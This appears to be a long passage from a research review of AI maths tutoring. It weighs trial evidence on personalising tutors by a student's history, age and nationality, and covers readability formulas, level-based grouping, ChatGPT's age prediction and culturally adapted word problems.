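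Oreopoulos and colleagues think the two features work better together because students who can't skip ahead have a reason to use the help. This is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

A trial on Eedi in 2026, run with Google DeepMind, comes closest to testing the learner profile of an LLM tutor in mathematics. The trial's public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), describes four groups. When a student gets a question wrong, the next step depends on the group:

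- Students in the first group see fixed explanations and practice questions.
- In the second, students chat with an AI tutor that receives the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception.
- The third group's AI tutor also receives the student's past performance, earlier misconceptions and position in the curriculum.
- A human tutor helps students in the fourth group, without AI.

Human tutors check every AI message before a student sees it. The main outcome is the score on STAR Maths, an independent standardised test that students take before and after. The plan was to recruit about 1,200, and Eedi reports that the trial began with 1,525 students in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools. Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026.

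The researchers designed the trial around the comparison between the two AI groups, which matters most for personalisation. With the planned number of students, Eedi Labs calculated a 99.2% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 SD from using a student's history, but only a 58.6% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.1 SD. The benefit in Taipei was between these two sizes, so the trial has a reasonable chance of detecting a similar one.

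The trial could find no difference even if personalisation is useful, because both AI tutors have information about the student's current mistake, which is often most of what a tutor needs. The student's history should matter more when the student keeps making the same mistake or when the real problem lies in an earlier topic. The human tutors might also narrow the difference between the groups by improving the messages from the AI that has less information.

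### Matching a tutor to a learning style

Some developers adapt a tutor to how students say they like to learn. Karerwa, Rolon-Merette and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 people in *Effects of Personalization in Large Language Model Tutors on Cognitive Load*. The researchers used a questionnaire to place each participant in one of two categories based on the Felder–Silverman model of learning styles. For the personalised version, they changed the tutor's instructions so that its tone, style and explanation structure suited the participant's category. Participants studied three maths topics and took a short quiz after each.

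Quiz accuracy did not differ significantly between the personalised and ordinary tutors, but participants' pupils dilated less with the personalised one. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers interpreted this as lower cognitive load (less strain on working memory).

It is unclear whether less effort is good for learning. An explanation may take less effort because it is clearer or because the student is thinking less. Karerwa and colleagues suggest that a benefit might appear over a longer period, but nobody has yet tested that with this tutor. Their study had only 40 people, so it could also easily have missed a gain in accuracy as small as the one in Taipei.

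Earlier research gives little reason to expect that matching teaching to a student's preferred learning style improves learning. In 2008, the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues reviewed the research on learning styles and found very few studies whose design could test whether matching works. Several of those contradicted the theory. A student's preference also isn't evidence of what the student knows.

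### What trials of access can show

Other trials compare students who use a tutor with students who get whatever they would have had without it. A school deciding whether to buy a tutor needs this comparison, although it doesn't show which feature helped.

The first Eedi trial, with 165 students, tested LearnLM under human supervision. According to Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, students' success rate on the next, harder topic was 66% after help from LearnLM, 61% after help from a human tutor and 56% after fixed hints. Eedi puts the probability that supervised LearnLM beats human tutoring on this measure at 93.6%, but calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions". Every LearnLM session used the learner profile, so the trial can't show that personalisation caused the lead. LearnLM's use of questions might explain it just as well.

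A trial in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor that students use through WhatsApp, found a larger gain. Oreopoulos and Low report that two sessions a week at school improved students' progress by about 0.36 SD. The sessions were in addition to normal teaching, so some of the gain may reflect more time spent on maths.

The same problem affects a recent English trial of Maths-Whizz, an adaptive program that calculates a "maths age" for each pupil and continually adjusts the level, pace and order of activities. The Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the trial, reports that pupils aged 6 to 10 in 63 primary schools used the program for an average of 32 minutes a week and made about one extra month's progress. The program was used on top of usual maths teaching (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Whizz Education*), so half an hour a week with a fixed set of exercises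 might have helped pupils as much.

Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, is the clearest example of why access and personalisation need separate tests. Oreopoulos and Low followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. Khan Academy used recent test scores to match practice to each student's level. The other year groups had their usual remedial teaching, which in most schools included some maths software.

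Students in the chosen year groups gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year, rising to about 0.08 SD in the second year. These averages include students who had done well enough to leave the remedial sessions. The researchers estimate that taking part for the full second year produced a gain of 0.14 SD. But the gains were similar to those predicted for the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI, though this comparison is approximate because the prediction comes from a separate, non-randomised study.

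Chat records show that almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. The typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one or two words long or came from clicking a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

An LLM can't tailor an explanation to a student who never asks for one, and it can infer little from a message that contains only "7". In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically on the exercise page, but students' messaging didn't detectably change. If this is typical, better learner profiles may make little difference until more students talk to their tutors.

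### Tutors that left students worse off

Some students have done worse with AI than without it. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a high-school maths trial by a team that included Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the Taipei study. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better during practice than students who never had access, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A restricted version that guided students avoided this harm but didn't raise their exam scores. Students may have used the unrestricted version to get answers and so missed the practice they needed.

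A larger trial took place at the University of Maryland, which planned to offer an AI assistant to all 40,000 students and asked for a test first (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes. The trial included 2,379 students, in subjects from English to biology. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, compared classes taking the same course and found that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in the online learning system by 0.90 SD.

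The researchers suggest that the assistant displaced other learning activities. Some of the fall in participation could be harmless if, for example, students asked the assistant questions instead of searching the course pages, but this wouldn't explain the lower grades. The researchers assigned professors to groups rather than individual students, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of students, and a few strict markers or dull lecturers in one group could noticeably affect the result. Even so, a loss of 0.37 SD is large enough to worry about.

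### Two Cambridge comparisons with human teachers

Two studies of AI maths tutoring from Cambridge were in the news in early December 2026, and they are easy to confuse.

*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes one of the trials, which Megan Ennion, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, ran at a sixth-form college. Students tried up to eight maths questions that she had made harder than anything they should be able to do at A level, the exams English students take at 18. She randomly assigned each student to get help from a human teacher, from a simplified version of Khanmigo called Tutor Me, or from the internet.

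*研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网, reports the results. Among the 149 students whose answers were analysed, those with the teacher solved the most problems. After the second of two 20-minute rounds, students with the AI tutor reported making significantly more effort than students with the teacher. After the task, 5.8% of the teacher's students (about 3) said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor (about 10) and 32% of those who had searched the internet (about 16), based on 154 usable questionnaires. The three groups were about equally willing to take on hard problems afterwards.

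Ennion believes the teacher was better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. If so, the teacher adapted to students in a way the AI tutor didn't. The trial can't confirm this, because students may also try harder or feel calmer simply because a person is there. It also measured how many problems students solved with help, which may differ from how many they could solve alone a week later. All the students came from one college.

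Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and exams organisation, carried out the other study. Its *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes teaching maths with AI as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers warned that the evidence for AI tutors is "lacking", at a time when the British government plans to provide them to disadvantaged students. Like Ennion's trial, the study compared human tutoring with a program, so it can't isolate the effect of personalisation.

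### Who gained and who lost

AI tutors could narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak students. In Taipei, the estimated gains were larger for beginners and for students at less selective schools. At the University of Maryland, Liu and colleagues estimated larger losses for first-generation students, whose parents did not complete a university degree. The Khanmigo trial found no clear differences by student characteristics or earlier achievement, but Oreopoulos and Low could rule out only large differences.

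The trials differ in too many ways for anyone to be certain why the pattern changed. One possible reason is how much students had to manage alone. The Taipei program chose the next problem, and students had to solve it before they could continue. In Maryland, the assistant was optional, so students had to decide when to use it and when to do the work themselves. Students with less experience of university, and nobody at home to ask about it, might find that harder to judge.

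Students who need help most may use a tutor least, or get less from using it. Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that weaker students gain less from each hour of practice on this kind of software. Barshay reports more encouraging levels of use in an Arizona study, in which about half of 6,000 middle-school students solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, a practice website with an AI tutor. They included English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage.

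Jing Liu, who led both this study and the Maryland trial, thinks students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher in maths than similar students who used it less or not at all. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were keener. Only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week, which is closer to what makers of educational software usually recommend.

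A difference in results between groups doesn't show that a tutor treated them differently. First-generation students in Maryland may have received the same kind of answers as everyone else and lost more because they relied on those answers more or had fewer other places to get help. A tutor might also give one group simpler explanations without affecting that group's grades in a single term.

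## Age: language, school stage and protection of minors

Age is one of the easiest facts for a tutor to get, but a developer still has to decide how the tutor should adapt to it. Age usually serves as a proxy for characteristics that matter more directly, such as reading level, stage in the curriculum, attention and maturity. It also determines whether the law treats a student as a child.

### Where age is a good guide

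Age is a fair guide to reading level across a wide age range, since most 15-year-olds can read harder text than most seven-year-olds, but it is much less useful within a single class. *Tailoring instruction to students’ learning levels to increase learning*, published by the research network J-PAL, cites a 2016 survey which found that only about half of grade 5 students in rural India, who are usually about ten, could read a grade 2 text.

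Where schools follow a set curriculum, age is a good guide to what a student's class is studying, but a poor guide to what the student has learned. J-PAL describes a 2015 evaluation in Delhi that found learning levels spanning five to six grades within every grade from 6 to 9. A tutor that knew only that one of these students was 13 could easily set work several years too advanced.

Age is a rough guide to how long a child can concentrate and which examples will seem babyish. But children of the same age vary a lot, and a tutor can get better evidence during the lesson, such as answers that shrink to one word.

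Legal status depends on age itself, so a 17-year-old is a minor in most countries however well she reads or does algebra.

### Easy words and easy mathematics

Developers and researchers often measure reading level with a grade-level score, which estimates the US school year a reader needs to have reached to understand a text. Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom AI*, give the widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula:

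grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here are two invented explanations of 1/4 + 1/3, with the numbers written as words to make the syllables easy to count:

- "Cut a cake into twelve equal slices. One quarter of the cake is three slices. One third is four slices. Three and four make seven. So the sum is seven twelfths."
- "To add one quarter and one third, convert both fractions to equivalent fractions with a common denominator of twelve, obtaining three twelfths and four twelfths, and then add the numerators to obtain seven twelfths."

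| | Cake explanation | Formal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 31 | 34 |
| Sentences | 5 | 1 |
| Syllables | 39 | 53 |
| Words per sentence | 6.2 | 34 |
| Syllables per word | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Grade-level score | 1.7 | 16.1 |

The cake explanation is at about the level of a seven-year-old, and the formal one is at the level of a student finishing university. Yet both use the same mathematics, turning the fractions into twelfths and adding them. Neither explains where the twelve comes from, which is probably what a student who answered 2/7 most needs to know. The formula can't detect this gap because it uses only counts of words, sentences and syllables.

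A writer can also lower the score without improving the explanation. Splitting the formal explanation into three sentences, without changing the number of words or syllables, would lower its score from 16.1 to 7.2. Some other formulas also count unfamiliar words, but a familiar word can still stand for a difficult idea. *ELI-Why* (2025), which tests explanations for readers with different educational backgrounds, uses one such formula.

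The problem "Half of a number is six more than a third of it. What is the number?" has a grade-level score of 0.8, so a six-year-old can supposedly read it, but most people would need algebra to find the answer, 36.

### Whether LLMs reach the level requested

Early chatbots were bad at writing for a particular age. In *Know Your Audience*, Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) asked four models 100 science questions, requesting answers for specific ages, school grades or difficulty levels. They scored the answers with Flesch Reading Ease, which uses the same counts as the grade-level formula but gives easier texts higher scores. On average, only about 15% of answers fell within the recommended range.

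Text for an 11-year-old should score between 90 and 100. ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.3 when the request was for an 11-year-old and 17.5 when it was for someone aged 22 or 23. Both averages indicate text that is harder to read than the formal explanation above, which scores 40. GPT-3 adapted a little, averaging 41.9 for the younger age and 32.8 for the older one.

The scores may have missed some adaptation. A classifier that Rooein and colleagues trained on the answers could reliably tell those written for "kids" from those written for adults, but it couldn't distinguish narrower age groups or school grades.

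Oh and colleagues tested a more thorough approach, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, into six versions, each for a different level from grades 1–2 to adult. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, in this case almost 1.3 million questions and answers that the researchers had sorted by reading level. On average, the fine-tuned versions hit the intended level 35.64 percentage points more often than the same model with instructions alone. They were about as accurate as the original on multiple-choice science questions.

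The researchers used the same seven readability formulas to sort the training answers and to score the results, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Better evidence comes from a survey in which 108 adults ranked six answers to the same question by level. Their rankings largely matched the intended order, with a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. But no children took part, so the survey doesn't show that a seven-year-old would understand the answers written for grades 1 and 2.

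Ordinary models in the same study rarely wrote for young children. When GPT-4o answered questions people typed into Google, only 1.4% of its answers were at the level of grades 1 to 4. Newer models may well follow a request for simple language better, but these results don't show whether they do.

Mathematics may also be harder to simplify than the subjects Oh and colleagues used for training, which ranged from art to science but did not include mathematics. An explanation of why the sky is blue can use "air" instead of "atmosphere", but a student learning fractions will eventually need the word "denominator".

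A developer can give a model more specific instructions than the learner's age. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026) uses five kinds of request for Arabic essays, ranging from one that doesn't mention a level to one that sets rules for sentence structure and vocabulary. The developer could also have software calculate each draft's readability score and ask the model to rewrite any that miss the target, though the model might just split its sentences into shorter ones.

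### Whether simpler wording helps children do mathematics

The most direct evidence comes from word problems, where a student has to understand a story before doing any mathematics. *Rewriting Math Word Problems to Improve Learning Outcomes for Emerging Readers*, by Almoubayyed, Bastoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in MATHia, an American maths tutor that doesn't rely on an LLM to teach. The researchers randomly gave 12,374 students either the original problems or versions rewritten by people. The writers followed a guide calling for clearer and simpler language, according to *Word Problems*, a summary of the experiment.

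Students who were still learning to read English well finished the rewritten problems faster, and more of them reached mastery. This is good evidence that difficult wording had slowed their progress. But mastery here means success within the program, which may not last, as the mastery rule in Tennessee showed. Most of the researchers worked for Carnegie Learning, the company that makes MATHia.

*Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, by the US research organisation WestEd, describes a similar experiment with test questions. It found that simplifying the language didn't change the mathematical knowledge the questions measured, and concluded that the simpler questions measured the maths of students learning English more accurately. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research, rated the study a well-implemented randomised trial. However, the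 study tested how well students could show what they already knew, so it doesn't establish whether simpler language helps them learn maths.

Good rewriting removes obstacles that have nothing to do with the mathematics. In an example from the Council for Exceptional Children's *ABC or 123*, a problem about a car accelerating onto an interstate with its low-fuel light on is rewritten to say only that a family is starting a road trip with half a gallon of gas left. The rewrite keeps words such as "equation" and "unknown", even though they are harder to read, because students need them to learn mathematics.

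Shorter sentences aren't always better either. In research on algebra word problems, students did much worse on texts longer than four sentences, and splitting long sentences increases the sentence count. Students may also want more detail. In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), teachers used an LLM to adapt problems for their classes. Eight student comments mentioned readability problems, but ten asked for longer, more detailed contexts, including more storytelling.

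A school can also improve the child's reading instead of simplifying the text. Using data from a large randomised trial, Gilbert found that a three-year reading programme in elementary schools raised later maths performance, and that better reading accounted for about half of the gain. That share comes from a mediation analysis, so it is less certain than the gain itself. Still, a tutor that always uses easy language could deprive a child of useful practice in reading mathematics.

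### Grouping children by level instead of age

Teaching at the Right Level is an alternative to teaching by age. Pratham, a large Indian education charity, designed it mainly for children in grades 3 to 5 who are well behind the curriculum. An instructor gives each child a short individual test to find their level, which in maths ranges from recognising single-digit numbers to doing division. For part of the day, children work with others at their level, so a ten-year-old who can't subtract may join eight-year-olds who can't either. Instructors retest the children regularly and move them up as they improve. The method had reached more than 80 million children in India and Africa by 2025, according to J-PAL.

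*Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) reports trials in four Indian states. The largest gains came in Uttar Pradesh, where Pratham staff and volunteers ran 40 days of intensive "learning camps" during school hours, followed by ten days in the summer. Camps run in 10-day bursts raised maths and language scores by 0.7 SD, and those run in 20-day bursts by 0.6 SD. Banerji heads Pratham but had no part in collecting or analysing the data.

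In Bihar and Uttarakhand, government teachers trained in the method mostly kept using the textbook for each grade and never regrouped their classes, and their students didn't improve measurably. In Haryana, schools set aside an hour a day for the method and government staff monitored it, and language scores rose by 0.15 SD. These schools also started with maths but dropped it after students made little progress, according to *The Limits of a “Great Buy”* (Ardington, Menendez and Thunde, 2026).

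Ardington and colleagues are sceptical of the method's reputation. Across trials in six countries, they counted 25 statistically significant gains, most of them below 0.2 SD, and 21 results with no significant effect. Similar camps run by Pratham in Assam had no measurable effect on their own, and nobody has worked out why. In the few studies that tested children again later, the gains had often shrunk or disappeared within a year. Some programmes also gave children extra lessons, which might have helped regardless of what they covered.

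Angrist and Meager, in *Implementation Matters*, think the weak results mostly reflect poor delivery. In one Bihar trial, summer camps raised the average maths score by 0.07 SD, but only 23% of children in the villages attended. If the camps had no effect on the others, the children who attended gained about 0.3 SD. Angrist and Meager apply a more elaborate version of this reasoning to trials in India and Kenya. They estimate an average gain of 0.42 SD when children actually receive the teaching and 0.85 SD when instructors follow the method closely. The 0.85 SD figure is more of a projection, since few programmes have come close to that standard. Angrist co-founded a charity that runs such programmes.

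Most of these trials changed the instructors, materials and timetable as well as the grouping. A trial in Kenya came closer to isolating the effect of grouping. All 121 schools got an extra first-grade teacher and split their class in two, but only 60 of them, chosen at random, split it by earlier attainment. J-PAL puts the benefit of grouping by attainment at 0.18 SD. Ardington and colleagues put it at 0.14 SD, which they note wasn't statistically significant.

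In Botswana, Angrist and Meager compared the usual version of the programme with one that tested children in more detail and grouped them more precisely. The added precision raised the effect by up to 0.22 SD. This result is the most relevant to a tutor's learner profile, because the two versions differed mainly in how closely the teaching matched each child.

Children may improve only at the skills they practise. *Targeting Foundational Skills at Scale* (de Barros and Lubozha, 2026) found that two years of a government programme in Zambia raised numeracy by 0.15 SD. The gains were much larger on the skills the programme taught, and there was no detectable effect on neighbouring areas of maths. Grade 7 exam scores did rise later, but this finding comes from a non-randomised comparison over time.

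*Impacts of Targeted Instruction with Mobile-Based Support on Teachers and Students* (2026), a trial in Côte d'Ivoire, found a similar problem with broad levels. Children moved up the programme's numeracy levels by 0.28 SD, but their gain on a separate test of number skills was only 0.08 SD and not statistically significant. Ardington and colleagues also found that children at the "subtraction" level answered only 35% of that test's subtraction questions correctly. A tutor that moved a child on after one such check could do so too soon.

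The trials are good evidence against using age alone to decide what a child studies, at least where many children are years behind, but weaker evidence about British or American classes where most students are close to the expected level. Software can avoid the timetable problems that held back teachers in Bihar, because it can give every child in a room a different problem. Rori, the WhatsApp tutor in the Ghana trial, takes some of its design from Teaching at the Right Level. But software only helps if children use it, and getting them to do so was a problem for Khanmigo.

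### How a chatbot decides that a user is under 18

Companies also use age to decide which protections a user gets. ChatGPT automatically applies extra safeguards to anyone who gives an age under 18 when signing up. Since a child can enter a false date of birth, OpenAI also predicts users' ages. Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the company began introducing age prediction on consumer accounts on 20 January 2026.

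OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. A prediction can override the date of birth a user has given and can change later. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits some features and reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay and dangerous viral challenges. The teen version has no advertising, and a parent with a linked account may be able to manage some settings. Users can still ask for help with schoolwork.

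To leave the teen version, an adult has to prove their age to Persona, an outside company, usually with a live selfie or a government ID. Persona deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass the ID to OpenAI. When OpenAI announced the plan, it acknowledged "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered it worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

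OpenAI admits that its age predictions aren't perfect, but its help page gives no error rate. Even a fairly accurate system could misclassify many adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and that the system correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults. It would put 90 minors and 90 adults in the teen version, so half of that version's users would be adults. The other ten minors would get the adult version without the extra safeguards.

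Being mistaken for a teenager should make little difference to a mathematics lesson, because none of the content limits OpenAI lists applies to the subject. The main drawbacks are the feature limits and having to show a face or an ID to remove them. The harm would be much greater if a developer also used the prediction to set the difficulty of lessons, because "under 18" covers both a child learning to count and a 17-year-old learning calculus.

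### Learners whose age misleads a tutor

An adult relearning fractions may need the same first steps as a ten-year-old, but can probably read longer sentences and may find cartoon pizzas patronising, so a recipe or a pay slip could make a better example. A tutor would start too far ahead if it assumed that adults know fractions, and would get the tone wrong if it assumed that anyone asking about them is a child. Age prediction could also mistake the adult for a child if it treats school topics as a sign of youth, though OpenAI doesn't specify which topics it treats this way.

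A tutor teaching algebra to a nine-year-old should set hard mathematics in short sentences. The problem about half of a number would suit this child. If the child solves it and can explain how, the tutor has good reason to set another equation, even if the school won't teach equations for several years. The child still needs every protection meant for a nine-year-old, because skill at algebra is not evidence that a child is ready for adult content.

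A teenager who reads in a second language may know the mathematics expected at their age and still fail a word problem. The tutor can check whether language is the obstacle by giving the same problem as an equation or in the student's first language. If the student solves that version, the wording was the difficulty, and easier mathematics would hold the student back.

The tutor could offer the kinds of help that US states give English learners in exams. Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez found in *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?* that the most common were bilingual word lists, reading questions aloud and flexible timing. For a fractions problem, the tutor could explain "denominator" in English and the student's home language, and use the English word from then on, since the student will meet it again in class.

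## Nationality: curriculum, language and cultural examples

Nationality is a less useful guide for a tutor than age. Citizenship does not affect how anyone learns to divide, so a developer who adds nationality to a learner profile is using it as a proxy for other facts. The tutor could find out most of these with one question.

| What the tutor needs to know | Why nationality is a poor guide | What the tutor could ask |
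|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Each German state sets its own, and Indian schools follow several different boards | "Which exam or textbook are you using?" |
| Language of lessons | An Indian student may learn maths in English, Hindi or a regional language | "What language are your maths lessons in?" |
| Notation and units | Students who move country keep their old habits for a while | "How do you write one and a half as a decimal?" |
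| Familiar settings | Students in one class have very different interests | "What would you like the problem to be about?" |
| Habits of learning | Students from one country differ widely | "Do you want to try it first or see an example?" |

A young child may not know which curriculum the school follows, so the school should supply that. A student may also not know that other countries write decimals differently, but the tutor can tell without asking that a student uses a decimal comma if they write one and a half as "1,5".

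An AI tutor can use a student's language of instruction to judge which mathematical words the student has met. The language does not indicate ability, though models may treat it as if it did. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Disadvantage* that it affected the difficulty of LLM explanations more than any other detail about an Indian student.

The last row is the most doubtful. One common stereotype is that East Asian students learn by memorising. A tutor could infer very little about one student from even an accurate national average, and matching teaching to a preferred style of learning has a poor record of improving learning. The student's last few answers are a better guide to whether a worked example would help.

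### One division problem in three countries

Suppose a charity shares 250,010 equally among four schools. Students in England, Germany and India would typically see this division written differently, although conventions vary between schools.

| | England | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £250,010 | 250.010 € | ₹2,50,010 |
| Calculation | 250,010 ÷ 4 | 250.010 : 4 | 2,50,010 ÷ 4 |
| Answer | £62,502.50 | 62.502,50 € | ₹62,502.50 |
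| Written layout | Divisor on the left, answer above | Everything on one line, answer after an equals sign | Divisor on the left, answer above or to the right |

The Indian number system groups the last three digits together and the rest in pairs, so a student in India would write 250,010 as 2,50,010 and read it as two lakh fifty thousand and ten, where a lakh is 100,000. In Germany, a comma marks the decimal and a full stop can separate thousands.

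The arithmetic is the same everywhere. Four goes into 25 six times with 1 left over, into 10 twice with 2 left over, and into 20 exactly five times. Four doesn't go into the next digit, 1, so the student writes a zero. Four then goes into 10 twice, and the remainder of 2 becomes the 5 after the decimal point or comma. A student who forgets the zero gets 6,252.50 and needs the same help in all three countries.

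Changing the currency can make the story unrealistic or the arithmetic harder. A rupee is worth roughly a penny, so if the tutor changes only the symbol, the Indian charity gives away about a hundredth as much money. That would be fine in a story about buying footballs but strange in one about building classrooms. If the tutor instead converts the amount at the current exchange rate, the story stays realistic, but the student has to do a different division, which may be harder.

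A ten-year-old who moves from Munich to Leeds might write the answer as 62.502,5. A program designed for English notation might reject this correct answer or read it as about 62.5. She may also read "1.250 litres" in an English problem as 1,250 litres. An error that large looks like a serious misunderstanding of place value, but she has only read the full stop as a thousands separator, as she learned to in Germany.

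A tutor that asked her to write one and a half as a decimal would discover this immediately. It could then let her keep the German layout, which works, while showing her the English one so that she can follow her new teacher. The label "German" would fit her for a few months at most, and it would be wrong from the first lesson for a German citizen who has always gone to school in Leeds.

### Whether familiar settings help

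The tutor also has to decide what a problem should be about. Much of the evidence concerns context personalisation, or rewriting problems around a student's interests. The best-known experiment is in Walkington's *Using Adaptive Learning Technologies to Personalize Instruction to Student Interests* (2013).

Candace Walkington surveyed the interests of 145 American ninth-graders (usually aged 14 or 15) and randomly assigned them to ordinary or personalised problems in one unit of an algebra program. People wrote the personalised versions, drawing on surveys and interviews with high-school students. In one ordinary problem, students estimated the cost of a new house at $46.50 per square foot. In the sports version, $46.50 was the price of a college football ticket.

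*Context Personalization in Algebra* (Walkington, 2012), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports a 10% advantage for the personalised group in writing algebraic expressions, the hardest skill in the unit. The group also gave 1.88 correct answers a minute, compared with 1.56 for the other students. These results could mean that the personalised problems were easier. The football problem, for example, is easier to read than the one about building costs.

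A later unit provides better evidence of learning, because by then everyone had ordinary problems. Students from the personalised group were still 6% better at writing expressions. The difference was 20% among students who had been struggling, but that group was only about 36 people, the bottom quarter of the sample.

EdSurge (2013) reported that each practice opportunity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.08 with personalised problems and by 1.04 with ordinary ones. At those rates, ten opportunities would raise a student's chance of answering correctly from 50% to about 68% with personalised problems and to about 60% with ordinary ones.

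A second experiment, *The Role of Situational Interest in Personalized Learning*, covered four units and 150 high-school students. Personalisation helped again, this time on classroom exams as well. The two experiments are encouraging but fairly narrow, since both used an algebra program and samples of about 150.

Other studies found no benefit from personalising problems. In *Impact of Personalization of Mathematical Word Problems on Student Performance*, Bates and Wiest gave fourth-graders a mix of textbook problems and versions based on their interests. The children did not do significantly better on the personalised ones.

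Walkington and Bernacki (2018), in *Personalizing Algebra to Students' Individual Interests in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, point out that many of the disappointing studies only swapped a few words, such as a name or a favourite food. In one of Walkington's studies, problems with superficial changes, like one about the diagonal of the pop star Selena Gomez's closet, triggered students' interest but had little effect on their performance.

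Walkington and Bernacki think it matters how students use numbers in their interests. One student they quote compared video-game units by their health and damage per attack, then asked which would win a fight. That reasoning is close to algebra, and a problem could build on it. Someone who plays the same game without thinking about the numbers has less to draw on. In Walkington and Bernacki's experiment, students who used numbers a lot in their interests seemed to benefit most from problems that built on this, while the others seemed to do best with superficial changes.

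Students can also write their own problems. Walkington, Bernacki and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of an Intervention Personalizing Mathematics*, randomly assigned 458 school and college students either to write problems or to solve ordinary ones. Those who wrote problems learned more algebra, but the difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how much of the work each student had done. Needing this adjustment weakens the result, because keen students probably did more of the work. Writing problems about popular culture made school students enjoy mathematics less.

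Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) combined 34 publications on personalising learning to students' interests. They found average gains of 0.55 SD in interest, 0.48 SD in retention and 0.36 SD in transfer (using knowledge in a new situation). The transfer figure comes from only 375 people. The retention effect was larger in studies that didn't assign students at random, so 0.48 SD is probably an overestimate of personalisation's causal effect.

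### Problems written by an LLM

*EDUMATH* (2025) tested LLM-written problems at two American schools. At the first, 82 fourth-graders completed weekly worksheets for four weeks. Each worksheet had a human-written problem and an LLM-written one on a topic their teachers thought they would like. At the second, 12 children got LLM-written problems customised for each of them. Children did about equally well on both kinds of problem but preferred the LLM's overall, and all but one child at the second school preferred them.

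Tasdelen and Bodemer (2025), in *Generative AI in the Classroom*, found a more positive result. Elementary-school students who received word problems personalised by an LLM were more motivated and interested, and performed better, according to the summary in *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*.

That study also shows how poorly a broad category predicts what one student will like. Eight American teachers surveyed their students' interests, then used GPT-4o to write 212 problems on topics such as sports and video games. Students wrote 160 comments saying the topic was something they disliked or didn't do, and 83 saying they liked it. One student was listening to Taylor Swift while solving a problem about her, and another hated her music. Nationality is far broader than the interests in these surveys, so it would presumably predict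 what a student likes even less well.

### Culturally adapted problems

In culturally responsive teaching, teachers build lessons on students' experiences, languages and communities. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, give two reasons to adapt word problems in this way. First, students have to picture the situation before they can do the mathematics, and picturing an unfamiliar one uses up working memory. Second, a problem set in someone else's world can make students feel that the lesson is for other people, and this feeling can reduce motivation and achievement.

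Familiar settings may make maths problems easier to understand, which fits the evidence that simpler wording helps students learning English. A child who has never seen baseball may have to work out what an inning is before starting the calculation. Suchdev and Lovato cite a 2026 study by Ntumi and colleagues, who found that culturally unfamiliar settings increased cognitive load and familiar ones improved clarity and engagement. Walkington cites a 1992 study of Hispanic students by Lopez and Sullivan in which personalised problems improved immediate performance, but Walkington's review of the earlier research found few clear learning gains.

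Familiarity also depends on more than nationality. Many American children don't go on canoe trips or ride in hot-air balloons. Walkington and Bernacki describe low-income Latino students who pointed out that they didn't do these things, unlike the people in their textbook.

The main objection is that an LLM may replace a student's actual life with a stereotype. An Indian student who likes chess might get only examples about cricket and mangoes. Supporters of culturally responsive teaching share this concern. Suchdev and Lovato cite the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, which warns teachers not to stop at names, food and festivals. A teacher can go further by learning about the families in the class, but a model given only the word "Pakistan" has to rely on its associations with the country.

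Those associations are often inaccurate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares four models' estimates of social norms with survey results from many societies. Every model estimated smaller differences between societies than the survey found. When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest match.

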